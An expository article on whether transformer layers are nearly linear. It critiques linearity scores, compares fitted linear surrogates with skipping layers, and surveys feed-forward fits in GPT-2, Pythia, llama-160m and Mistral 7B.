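# Replacing transformer layers with linear maps, and what it shows about how the layers compute

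## Transformer layers, linear maps and ways of intervening on a layer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to about a hundred in large ones, before it predicts the next token. Researchers can often replace a single layer in the middle of a trained model with one fixed matrix and lose little on common measures of quality, even though every layer contains nonlinear operations, which textbooks treat as the source of the network's power. This matters for compression, because a matrix takes far less computation to run than a layer, and for interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward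 Block?* (Whipp, 2026), a single-author preprint, uses the share of a block's behaviour that one linear map reproduces to measure how nonlinear the block is. It is less clear whether a successful replacement in a running model also shows how nonlinear the replaced layer is.

### What a layer computes

The vectors that pass from layer to layer form what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It holds one vector for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a layer as two such additions, one from an attention sub-layer and one from a feed-forward sub-layer.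 With the normalisation that modern models apply before each of them, layer $l$ turns the vector $x_i^{l-1}$ at position $i$ into $x_i^{l}$ as follows:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_1^{l-1}),\dots,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{l-1})\big)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})\big)$$

The difference $x_i^{l} - x_i^{l-1}$ is the layer's update. Not every model runs attention before feed-forward. In the Pythia family of open models, the two run in parallel, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark note in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024).

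Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head adds up transformed vectors from the current and earlier positions. Writing $x$ for the normalised vectors, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

where $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ are learned matrices and $d_h$ is the width of the head. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. If someone froze the weights $a_{ij}$, the rest of the head would be linear in $x$, a point that Elhage and colleagues use heavily. The nonlinearity lies in the dependence of the weights on the text.

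The feed-forward sub-layer works on each position separately. It computes $g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}}$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ usually expands the vector to about four times its length, $W_{\text{out}}$ returns it to its original length, and $g$ is a nonlinear activation function applied to each number separately. GPT-2 uses a smooth function called GELU for $g$. Llama models use a gated variant that multiplies two projections of the input.

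Normalisation is the remaining nonlinear part, and the easiest to overlook. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes it nonlinear. Were the standard deviation the same for every token, LayerNorm would be an affine map, that is, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. (From here on "linear map" includes the constant.)

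Suppose now that the activation function were missing. Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, another single-author preprint, writes out what happens to the feed-forward sub-layer: its two matrices multiply into one, $A = W_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$, and the constants merge in the same way. The residual addition does not prevent the collapse, since $x + xA = x(I+A)$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A whole stack of such layers gives

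$$x(I+A_1)(I+A_2)\cdots(I+A_L) = xM,$$

with a single matrix $M$, however large $L$ is. Depth still affects how such a network trains, as *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) explains, but it adds nothing to what the network can express.

A language model would lose even more. A matrix that acts on one position at a time carries nothing from one token to another, so a model built only from such maps would have to predict each token from the one just before it (and perhaps its position). It would be no better than the zero-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyse, which can at best learn how often one token follows another. Real language models do far more, so their nonlinear parts must matter somewhere, but how much they matter in any one layer remains open.

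### Fitting a linear map and scoring the fit

To find the matrix that best imitates a layer, researchers run the trained model over some text, the calibration data, and record the vector $x_n$ that enters the layer and the vector $y_n$ that leaves it at each position $n$. They then choose the matrix $A$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_n \lVert y_n - (x_nA + b)\rVert^2 .$$

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the fit needs no iterative training. Balogh solves it on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, with a small penalty on large entries in $A$ (ridge regression). The resulting map becomes a linear surrogate when it replaces the layer in the model.

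The usual score for the fit is R², the share of the variance in $y$ that the map accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \lVert y_n - \hat y_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert y_n - \bar y\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat y_n$ is the map's prediction and $\bar y$ the mean output. A score of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means that the map does no better than a constant guess at the mean.

A one-dimensional example shows how R² behaves. If the "layer" is the function $\max(0,x)$, which has a kink at zero, and the recorded inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, then the outputs are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, with mean 0.6. The best line is $0.5x + 0.6$. Its squared errors add up to 0.70 and the squared distances of the outputs from their mean add up to 3.20, so R² is 1 − 0.70/3.20, or 0.78. If the calibration data had contained only the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the line $y = x$ would fit them exactly and R² would be 1, although the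 function is the same. On all five inputs, that line has an R² of −0.56, which is worse than predicting the mean every time. Whipp computes R² on a held-out fifth of the recorded tokens, which guards against overfitting but would not reveal the kink if the held-out inputs were also all non-negative.

For vectors, the sums run over every coordinate, so coordinates with large variance dominate the score. If one coordinate has a hundred times the variance of another, and the map fits the large one perfectly and the small one not at all, R² is still 0.99. Papers also define R² differently. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), also a single-author preprint, divides by the sum of squared outputs without subtracting the mean. With that formula, the first line above would score 0.86 instead of 0.78. The choice of $y$ matters more, because a high score for one choice does not imply a high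 score for another. Whipp fits the output of the feed-forward sub-layer, and Salfati fits the update of the whole layer. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) gives most prominence to a score for the layer's full output, including the incoming stream.

### Measuring the damage to the model

R² describes vectors inside the network, so measuring how a change affects the predictions requires running the altered model to the end. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the last step as normalising the final vector, multiplying it by an "unembedding" matrix with one output for each token in the vocabulary, and applying a softmax to get a probability for every possible next token.

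Perplexity compares these probabilities with the text that actually follows. If the model gives the true next token at position $n$ the probability $p_n$, then over $N$ positions

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n\Big).$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that splits its probability evenly among four tokens, including the correct one, at every step has a perplexity of 4. Because perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, a one-point rise reflects a larger increase in loss when the starting perplexity is lower. A rise from 10 to 11 adds 0.095 to the average loss, while a rise from 60 to 61 adds only about 0.017.

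Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the altered model's predictions with the original model's, rather than with the true text. If the original gives token $t$ the probability $p(t)$ and the altered model gives it $q(t)$, the divergence at that position is $\sum_t p(t)\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Researchers average this value over many positions.

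Perplexity can stay the same even when the KL divergence is large. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens and a text of two positions, suppose the original model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 at the first position and 0.2 at the second, and the altered model gives it 0.2 and then 0.8. Both models have a perplexity of 2.5, but the KL divergence is 0.83 at each position because the altered model has reversed both predictions. Unchanged perplexity therefore means that the average loss is the same, though predictions for individual tokens may have changed. Some studies also report the share of positions where the most probable token stays the same, or accuracy on question-answering and arithmetic benchmarks.

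### Ways of intervening on a layer

Five interventions recur in the experiments. They differ in what still runs once the change is in place.

| Intervention | What happens at layer $l$ | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping | The stream passes through unchanged | All other layers; nothing of layer $l$ |
| Constant mean output | Every token receives the same added vector, the layer's average update on the calibration data | All other layers; at $l$, one fixed addition |
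| Linear surrogate | A fitted matrix and constant compute the update | All other layers; at $l$, one matrix multiplication for each position |
| Interchange | Layers $l$ and $m$ exchange places | Every layer, once each, with two of them at the wrong depth |
| Layer copying | The weights of layer $m$ overwrite those of layer $l$ | Every layer except $l$; layer $m$ runs twice |

Skipping a layer and replacing its update with a constant are both special cases of the linear surrogate. If the surrogate computes the update as $xA+b$, the constant has $A=0$, and skipping has both $A=0$ and $b=0$. With an unpenalised fit, the squared error on the fitting data therefore cannot increase from skipping to the constant to the surrogate. Perplexity can follow a different order, because later layers may be sensitive to an error that adds little to the squared error.

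All three also work on a sub-layer. Whipp and Balogh replace only the feed-forward part, so attention still moves information between tokens at that depth. Salfati fits a surrogate to whole layers, so the surrogate replaces attention too.

Interchanging two neighbouring layers tests whether their order matters, which has little to do with whether they are linear. Let $f$ and $g$ be the layers' update functions. A stream $x$ leaves the two layers as $x + f(x) + g(x+f(x))$ in the normal order and as $x + g(x) + f(x+g(x))$ after the exchange. The results are close when neither update depends much on what the other layer has just added. Two perfectly linear layers, with $f(x)=xA$ and $g(x)=xB$, give results that differ by $x(AB-BA)$, which can be large. Two strongly nonlinear layers can be swapped without any effect if they respond to separate parts of the stream.

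Copying tests whether one layer's function can work in another layer's place. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, take this furthest by overwriting a whole stretch of middle layers with the weights of the centre layer, so that the same layer runs repeatedly. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, another single-author preprint, compares copying with interchange directly and warns that researchers often conflate the two when they call layers "equivalent". Garcia calls copying "replacement", a word other authors use for surrogates, and Lad and colleagues call skipping "zero ablation". Some experiments also retrain part or all of the model after the change, which the literature calls healing. A score measured after healing includes whatever the model recovered or newly learned during retraining.

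### Three readings of a cheap replacement

If replacing a layer with a surrogate barely changes perplexity, one explanation is that the layer was already computing something close to a linear map. Razzhigaev and colleagues proposed this when they suggested that transformers may operate more linearly than people had assumed. If they are right about a given layer, the surrogate should reproduce most of the layer's update, and it should do better than skipping the layer wherever that update matters.

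Redundancy would give the same perplexity. Other layers may supply similar information, or later layers may change their outputs to compensate for the damage. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections encourage this because training may produce many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, none of which is indispensable. The surrogate's success would then be weak evidence about the function it replaced, since a poor approximation, or none at all, might have worked as well.

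The result may also hold only for the text, task and score used in the test. The function with the kink looked linear when every input was zero or positive, and a layer may look linear on encyclopedia articles for the same reason. A layer's inputs also depend on the rest of the network, and Salfati argues that the layer's linearity depends on the vectors that the unaltered earlier layers supply. An average over thousands of tokens can also hide a serious failure on a few of them.

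More than one of these readings can be true at once. A layer could be almost linear on ordinary prose and sharply nonlinear on arithmetic, with later layers compensating in both cases for part of what is lost when it is replaced. The layer above it could be strongly nonlinear on all text and still be dispensable. A single perplexity figure from one replacement can't distinguish these possibilities, but comparing the replacement with skipping the layer narrows them down. If perplexity rises only a little with the linear map but a lot when the layer is skipped, the model's predictions depend on something the layer provides, and a linear map is enough to provide it on that text.

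## Linearity of a layer's output and linearity of what the layer adds

The idea that transformer layers are nearly linear rests largely on the linearity scores of about 0.99 that Razzhigaev and colleagues reported for models in the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They compared the vectors entering and leaving each layer, so the scores cover the layer's full output, most of which is usually the layer's own input. Later measurements of only what each layer adds to its input vary far more, from below 0.2 to above 0.9 in one model.

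### How the score works

Let the matrix $X$ have one row for each token position, containing the vector that enters the layer there, and let $Y$ contain the vectors that leave. Razzhigaev and colleagues subtract the mean row from each matrix and divide each by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ are the results, then

$$\text{linearity score} = 1-\min_A \lVert \tilde XA-\tilde Y\rVert^2 .$$

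The linearity score adapts Procrustes similarity, an older measure of how well one cloud of points matches another after a rotation or reflection, by allowing any matrix $A$. Since $A$ can also stretch or shrink, dividing $X$ by its norm makes no difference, and dividing $Y$ by its norm sets the total variance to 1. The score is therefore the ordinary R² of the layer's full output, computed on the same vectors used to fit $A$. A score of 0.99 means that the best matrix leaves 1% of the variance unexplained.

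Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed part of this difficulty. When they subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored only the difference, linearity fell markedly. They also found that the layers' contributions were small compared with the residual stream, and concluded that the linearity was less straightforward than it had first seemed. Salfati cites the 0.99 linearity score without this caveat.

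They also cautioned that averages can hide large errors. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, the linear map's error is much larger on a few tokens than on the rest. They suggested that rare features on a few tokens may trigger strongly nonlinear processing that matters a great deal for the model's behaviour, but they did not test this.

### Why small updates produce a high score

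A little algebra shows how much of the score comes from the residual connection. From here on $X$ and $Y$ are the centred matrices, and $U = Y - X$ is the centred update. For any matrix $A$,

$$Y - XA = U - X(A-I).$$

Every map $A$ for the output thus corresponds to one map $B = A - I$ for the update, with exactly the same errors. The best map for the output and the best map for the update leave the same squared error, $E$. The scores differ only because one divides $E$ by the size of the output and the other by the size of the update:

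$$\text{score} = 1-\frac{E}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}, \qquad R^2_U = 1-\frac{E}{\lVert U\rVert^2}.$$

Eliminating $E$ gives

$$\text{score} = 1-(1-R^2_U)\,\frac{\lVert U\rVert^2}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the update is a tenth as large as the output, so that the ratio of squares is 0.01. If a linear map explains only a fifth of the update's variance, the score is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.992$. If the map explains none of the variance, the score is still 0.99. The table gives the score for updates of other sizes.

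| Size of update relative to output | Score if the update fit is 0 | Score if it is 0.2 | Score if it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9975 | 0.998 | 0.99975 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.928 | 0.991 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.975 |

A score of about 0.99 can therefore come from a small update that no linear map predicts at all, or from an update three times as large that is 90% linear. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing the size of the update.

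The column for an update fit of 0 has a simple interpretation. It is the score of the identity matrix, and so the score a researcher would get by skipping the layer. If $s_0$ stands for that value, the formula rearranges to

$$R^2_U = \frac{\text{score}-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

The update fit thus measures what fraction of the gap between skipping the layer and reproducing it perfectly is closed by the best linear map. It is a much better measure of whether a layer computes something linear than the linearity score, which may be high only because the layer changes the stream very little.

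Salfati's experiments with GPT-2 show that small amounts of variance can be very important to the model's predictions, so the part of a layer's output that a linear map misses may still matter even if it is only 1% of the variance. Two directions out of 768 account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 3 (counting from 0). When Salfati projected the activations in layers 3 to 8 onto the 64 directions with the most variance, which together account for about 99% of it, perplexity rose from 47 to 524. With 256 directions and about 99.9% of the variance, it was 145. This test altered several layers and removed whole directions, so the figures don't carry over to a linear map with the same total error.

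The unexplained parts can also add up over depth. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that layers that each seem linear can combine to give nonlinear results. Exactly linear layers can't do this, because together they are equivalent to a single matrix. Any nonlinearity in the whole must therefore come from the parts that the linear maps don't explain. In a 32-layer model, unexplained parts worth 1% of the stream's variance per layer would add up to roughly a third of the variance, if they are uncorrelated and the stream stays about the same size.

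### Measurements of the update itself

*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (Zhao, Pascual and colleagues, 2021) measured linearity without the residual connection before the 0.99 result. The study trained linear maps to imitate the core of each attention and feed-forward sub-layer in BERT, an early transformer that reads a text in both directions, and took the average cosine similarity between the imitated and real outputs, leaving out the residual connection. Vectors in BERT tend to point in similar directions anyway, which makes a high cosine easy to reach. The study therefore subtracted the average cosine between random pairs of vectors and rescaled the rest so that a perfect fit still scored 1, which is the same kind of correction as the formula with $s_0$ above. By this measure, the feed-forward parts were strongly nonlinear, most of all in the middle layers, and both kinds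 of sub-layer became more linear towards the end of the network.

They may have overstated the nonlinearity somewhat, because they trained their linear maps by gradient descent for three passes over the data. Whipp shows that gradient descent can stop far short of the best linear map. On a GPT-2 feed-forward sub-layer, it reached an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, while the exact least-squares solution reaches 0.95.

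Salfati fitted the update of whole layers with an exact method, in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open model with 32 layers. Mistral's update fit rises with depth:

| Layer of Mistral 7B | Update fit |
|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.452 |
| 15 | 0.580 |
| 25 | 0.638 |
| 31 (last) | 0.930 |

For GPT-2, Salfati gives a single rounded value, about 0.95 at every depth. Salfati concludes that Mistral's early layers build features nonlinearly while its late layers refine them almost linearly. However, the fit rises unevenly, by less than 0.2 between layers 5 and 25 and then by almost 0.3 over the last six layers. In most of Mistral's middle layers, a linear map misses between a third and a half of the update, so these layers are less linear than a score of 0.99 suggests. If a middle layer's update were a fifth as large as its output, a fit of 0.58 to the update would still produce a linearity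 score of about 0.98 for the output.

The reliability of these values depends on how the map was fitted. Salfati used ridge regression on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text. The map could predict only the output directions that together account for 95% of the update's squared size. According to the paper's description of the method, Salfati computed R² on the same tokens used to fit the map and used held-out text only to measure perplexity.

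With so few tokens, fitting and scoring on the same data can inflate the score considerably. Mistral's vectors have 4,096 entries, so there are only two tokens for each entry. Least squares without a penalty would explain about half the variance of an update made of pure noise, because the matrix has so many free parameters. For GPT-2, with 768 entries, it would explain about 9%. The ridge penalty reduces this effect, and the score of 0.17 at layer 0 of Mistral suggests that the reduction was strong there. But a penalty of fixed strength has the most effect where the recorded vectors are small. If the stream grows with depth and Salfati used the same penalty throughout (the paper does not give its strength), part of the rise from 0.17 to 0.93 could come from the penalty having less effect in deeper layers.

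Salfati's R² doesn't subtract the mean, so a map's R² also rises if it reproduces a constant vector that the layer adds to every token. If this constant vector accounted for four-fifths of the squared size of GPT-2's updates, an R² of 0.95 would drop to 0.75 once the mean was subtracted. Salfati doesn't report the size of that vector.

Restricting the fit to the top directions has the opposite effect. The map can't predict the remaining 5% of the update, so no fit can score much above 0.95 unless the chosen directions happen to hold more than 95% of it. GPT-2's constant 0.95 across layers is therefore about the highest score the procedure allows, and it could hide differences between the layers. Whipp's held-out fits for GPT-2's feed-forward sub-layers alone range from 0.22 to 0.996, which makes it unlikely that the layers are all equally linear, though attention's contribution may be more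 linear than the feed-forward part. A few dominant directions could also account for much of the difference. Even in the sub-layer where Whipp finds 0.996, the median fit for a single output coordinate is only 0.16.

A low value can reflect missing information as well as nonlinearity. Salfati's map predicts the update at each position from the vector at that position alone, whereas attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. An attention head that always copied a transformed version of the previous token's vector would be perfectly linear in the sequence as a whole, yet a map given only the current token's vector would predict its output badly. The problem is greatest at layer 0, where each vector still represents one token without any context. No function of that vector, linear or not, could predict what attention brings in from the rest of the text. Mistral's 0.17 at layer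 0 therefore reflects both nonlinearity and missing information, so it is weak evidence that early layers are mainly nonlinear. Separating the two would require comparing the map with a more flexible predictor, such as a small nonlinear network given the same single vector. If the network predicted the update no better than the map, the shortfall would come from missing context.

### The score on more recent models

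Much of the work on newer models has kept the original score. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) extended it to single tokens in 13 models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3. A token's nonlinearity is the distance between its actual output vector and the linear map's prediction. They also trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a token's vectors, and found that nonlinearity tended to be lower for tokens whose preceding text was easier to reconstruct. The correlation ranges from 0.05 in Llama 3 8B to 0.56 in Gemma 2 9B. But by the algebra above, the distance equals the error in predicting the token's update. A token that the layers barely change will have a small error whether or not the change is linear, so the correlations may partly reflect the size of the updates.

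*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) reports almost perfect linearity, with and without the residual, in LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that combine Mistral 7B with an image encoder. The text result provides almost no evidence of linearity, because it rests on 1,563 tokens from 16 examples, and each vector has 4,096 entries. When there are fewer tokens than entries, some matrix almost always fits every recorded output exactly, so even a layer with random outputs would score 1. The image result has a better basis, with 21,964 tokens, though a target unrelated to the input would still score about 0.19. As printed, the formula for the score without the residual also subtracts the input from the output without dividing by the size of the difference. The matrix can absorb the subtraction, as $B$ did above, so the printed formula gives exactly the same number as the score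 for the full output.

Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, leave out the residual by fitting only the attention outputs, in models including Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They rank layers by an upper limit on the error of the linear fit, which adds up how far the squared correlation with the input falls below 1 in each direction of the output. The limit can rank layers, but it gives little information about how linear they are. If all 4,096 directions had a correlation of 0.99 with the input, the limit would be about 82 times the output's variance, although the error of the best linear fit can never exceed that variance.

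No one seems to have published linear fits of layer updates at different depths for models released in 2025 or 2026. The most direct measurement of how the linearity of a whole layer's update changes with depth is still Salfati's set of five values for Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, reported in a single-author preprint.

### What happens to linearity during training

Using open models with published checkpoints, Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the average linearity score fell gradually during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. These scores include the residual, so they also fall when the updates grow, and the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the layers learn to compute less linear functions. If the update fit stays at 0.5 while the update grows from a tenth to a fifth of the output's size, the score drops from 0.995 to 0.98 without any change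 in how linear the layer is.

They also measured linearity, without the residual, before and after fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a model to a task. They fine-tuned seven models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on three language-understanding tasks from the SuperGLUE benchmark and on predicting which of two answers people prefer. Linearity increased in all 28 combinations of model and task. The increase was below 0.1 in 23 of them, and the largest, 0.38, came from OPT-1.3B on yes-or-no questions about a passage. The pretraining values include the residual, so the fall during pretraining and the rise during fine-tuning are changes in different quantities. The paper doesn't specify which text was used to measure the increase. If it was the fine-tuning text, its narrower range of inputs could make a layer easier to fit even if the layer's function had hardly changed.

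In a further experiment they tried to influence linearity directly. They pretrained small models with the Mistral architecture, of 150 million and 650 million parameters, on simple stories and textbook-style text. To the usual loss they added a penalty on the angle between the vectors of neighbouring layers:

$$L_{\text{cosine}} = \lambda \sum_i \big(1-\cos(x^{i}, x^{i-1})\big),$$

where $x^i$ is a token's vector after layer $i$ and $\lambda$, here 0.5, sets the strength. The penalty pulls neighbouring vectors into line, and one might expect that to make the layers more linear. Instead the scores fell at every layer, while the models improved. The larger model's average on SuperGLUE rose from 43.3 to 46.1 and the smaller one's from 41.1 to 42.8. GPT-4's ratings of the stories they wrote went from 5.39 to 6.08 and from 4.86 to 5.44. A penalty on the squared distance between neighbouring vectors,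 tried on the smaller model, had no consistent effect on SuperGLUE.

The distinction between output and update removes most of the contradiction that Razzhigaev and colleagues see in the fall in linearity. They specify in their conclusion that the fall is in the score without the residual. A penalty that keeps neighbouring vectors close can hold the score of the full output near 1 while the small remaining update becomes harder for a linear map to predict. Why it becomes harder is an open question. They hypothesise that the model compensates for its restricted vectors with stronger nonlinear processing. It is also possible that the updates lose their linear part first. A later layer can build a linear transformation into the matrices with which it reads the stream, so losing that part might do little harm, and what remained would be less linear without any increase in nonlinear processing.

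The benchmark gains are also too uncertain to be strong evidence. About a third of the larger model's gain comes from one task, BoolQ, and four of the smaller model's ten measures got worse. Some scores on two-way questions are close to chance, and the paper doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated pretraining runs. Even reliable gains would not show that lower linearity made the models better. The penalty changed both linearity and performance, and it may have improved performance in another way, such as by keeping the stream in a form that all layers can use. If the penalised models depend more on nonlinear computation, their performance should drop more than that of the ordinary models when a fitted linear map replaces a layer's update. Razzhigaev and colleagues did not report that comparison.

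## Putting a linear map in place of a single layer

The R² of a linear map fitted to a layer does not reliably predict how much perplexity will rise when the map replaces the layer. In one of Whipp's experiments, a map that explained 96% of the variance in a feed-forward sub-layer's output almost tripled the perplexity of a small Llama-style model. In a larger model of the same kind, maps that explained about 5% of the variance raised perplexity by about a quarter at most.

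### Which part of the layer the map replaces

A linear map of this kind moves no information between tokens, so replacing a whole layer with one also removes the layer's attention. If the model then performs worse, the matrix may approximate the layer's nonlinear function poorly, or the model may lack information that attention would have brought in at that depth.

In *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues made an early attempt to compare the parts of a layer. They fitted a separate matrix to each attention sub-layer, feed-forward sub-layer and normalisation step in a 24-layer GPT-2. They then replaced one kind of part in every layer from a chosen depth to the end, and counted how often the model's top prediction stayed the same. Replacing attention changed the prediction least often, even though it prevented tokens from receiving anything from earlier tokens after that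 depth. They speculate that the exchange of context is often complete by then. They also note that the comparison may be unfair, because replacing the feed-forward sub-layers disturbs the attention that still runs above them. Erdogan and colleagues later built their compression method on the same least-squares substitution for attention.

Salfati replaced the whole last layer of Mistral 7B's 32 with a linear map, using 6.3 million parameters in place of 218 million. Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text rose by 1.71 from a baseline of about 11.3. Skipping only the layer's feed-forward part raised it by 3.05, and replacing that part's output with its mean for every token raised it by 4.51, even though the mean's squared error on the fitting data can't be larger than that of skipping. The linear map did less damage than either while also removing attention, so the predictions depend on something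 that varies from token to token at this layer, and a linear map can supply much of it. The test text was only 16 samples long, and the last layer is a favourable one to replace because no later layer can magnify the errors.

### Fits for 36 feed-forward sub-layers

Whipp excluded attention by replacing only feed-forward sub-layers. The survey covers GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, three small models with 12 layers each and vectors of 768 entries. GPT-2 and Pythia use the GELU activation, and llama-160m uses the gated variant. Whipp recorded about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for each sub-layer and solved the least-squares problem exactly. The table gives the held-out R², with layers counted from 0.

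| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

No single rule about depth fits all three columns. GPT-2 is most linear near the start and least linear in layers 5 to 9, while Pythia becomes steadily more linear over the same layers. At layer 1, a linear map explains 95% of the variance in GPT-2 and raises perplexity by 1.1 points, but in Pythia it explains only 45% and raises perplexity by 63 points. Since both models use GELU and have the same width and depth, the activation function can't determine which layers are nearly linear.

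The individual scores are not reliable to two decimal places. When Whipp repeated the fits on five different splits of the data, the scores typically varied by about 0.02. Layer 10 of GPT-2 varied much more, scoring 0.67 in the survey, 0.74 in a run with twice as many tokens, and 0.43 on average over the five splits. Small differences between neighbouring layers therefore mean little, but this variation is too small to explain the gap between 0.996 and 0.22. The pattern of scores across layers is also similar on two other kinds of text.

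The sub-layer on which gradient descent reached only 0.25 is in layer 1 of GPT-2. Gradient descent corrects a linear map's error along each input direction at a speed proportional to the variance of the inputs in that direction. At this layer the largest variance is about 30 million times the smallest, so after 3,000 steps the map has barely begun to use the low-variance directions. Whipp estimates that it needs about 50,000 steps.

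### What the linear map misses

The part that a linear map misses could still have a simple form, such as products of two features, which a gated feed-forward layer computes by design. Whipp tested this by freezing the best linear map and training a rank-16 bilinear term to add to it, which amounts to sixteen products of two weighted sums of the input. The term raised R² by less than 0.01 in more than half of the 36 sub-layers, and by 0.13 at most. It did not help more where the linear map missed more. At layer 4 of llama-160m, for example, the map leaves 61% of the variance unexplained, and the products recover 0.4%.

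The test used only sixteen products, while each of these sub-layers has 3,072 hidden units. The result rules out a remainder made mostly of a handful of products, but the test would not detect a sum of several hundred, and Whipp accepts that a higher rank might recover more. A small two-layer network with twice the map's parameters did only slightly better than the products. It raised the score from 0.40 to 0.48 at layer 1 of llama-160m, and from 0.74 to 0.77 at layer 10 of GPT-2. The remainder seems to depend on many hidden units at once.

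Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder that the linear map leaves unexplained in GPT-2 Small, using the tenth of tokens where the map's error is largest. On held-out tokens, the polynomials explained at most 6% of this remainder at layer 9 and 26% at layer 11. Clustering the tokens and fitting a separate cubic to each cluster did not help at layer 9. Balogh concludes that the nonlinear part works like a set of switches and that no smooth curve will describe it.

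That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the fits had too little data and perhaps the wrong inputs. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients for each output, and Balogh had only about 7,000 tokens to fit them on, so the higher-degree fits would probably score poorly on held-out data even if the function is smooth. The 50 variables were the input directions with the most variance. They keep over 95% of the variance but may leave out the directions that matter most to the output. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) reports that quadratics explain well over 95% of the output variance of small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, so smooth functions can approximate at least some feed-forward networks well. However, the paper's formulas assume inputs with a bell-shaped distribution, and the inputs inside a transformer are very far from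 that.

### One direction can carry the score

A linear map in place of GPT-2's layer 2 scores 0.996, but its median output coordinate scores only 0.16. To explain the gap, Whipp restricted the map to a small number of directions and looked for the smallest number that still reached 90% of the full score. One direction is enough for this layer, because the map predicts one very large component of the output and little else. Layer 0 of Pythia has a slightly lower score of 0.92, but its median coordinate scores 0.89, and it needs 376 directions to reach 90% of its full score. Of the two sub-layers, only Pythia's is nearly linear in the ordinary sense.

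That component may come from very few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few entries in the residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the typical entry. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token of a text. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found them in three of GPT-2's 768 coordinates, with values around 3,000.

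If a sub-layer writes such massive values, a linear map will fit it almost perfectly, even though the underlying computation could be strongly nonlinear. A linear map can fit any function whose inputs fall into two tight clusters, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. Suppose one token in 128 (the length of Whipp's text segments) receives an output vector a hundred times as long as the others. A map that gives the correct output for this token and the mean of the other outputs for the rest scores about 0.99. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the massive values in Llama 2 7B to a few feed-forward sub-layers that act roughly as quadratic functions of their input, amplifying one particular direction.

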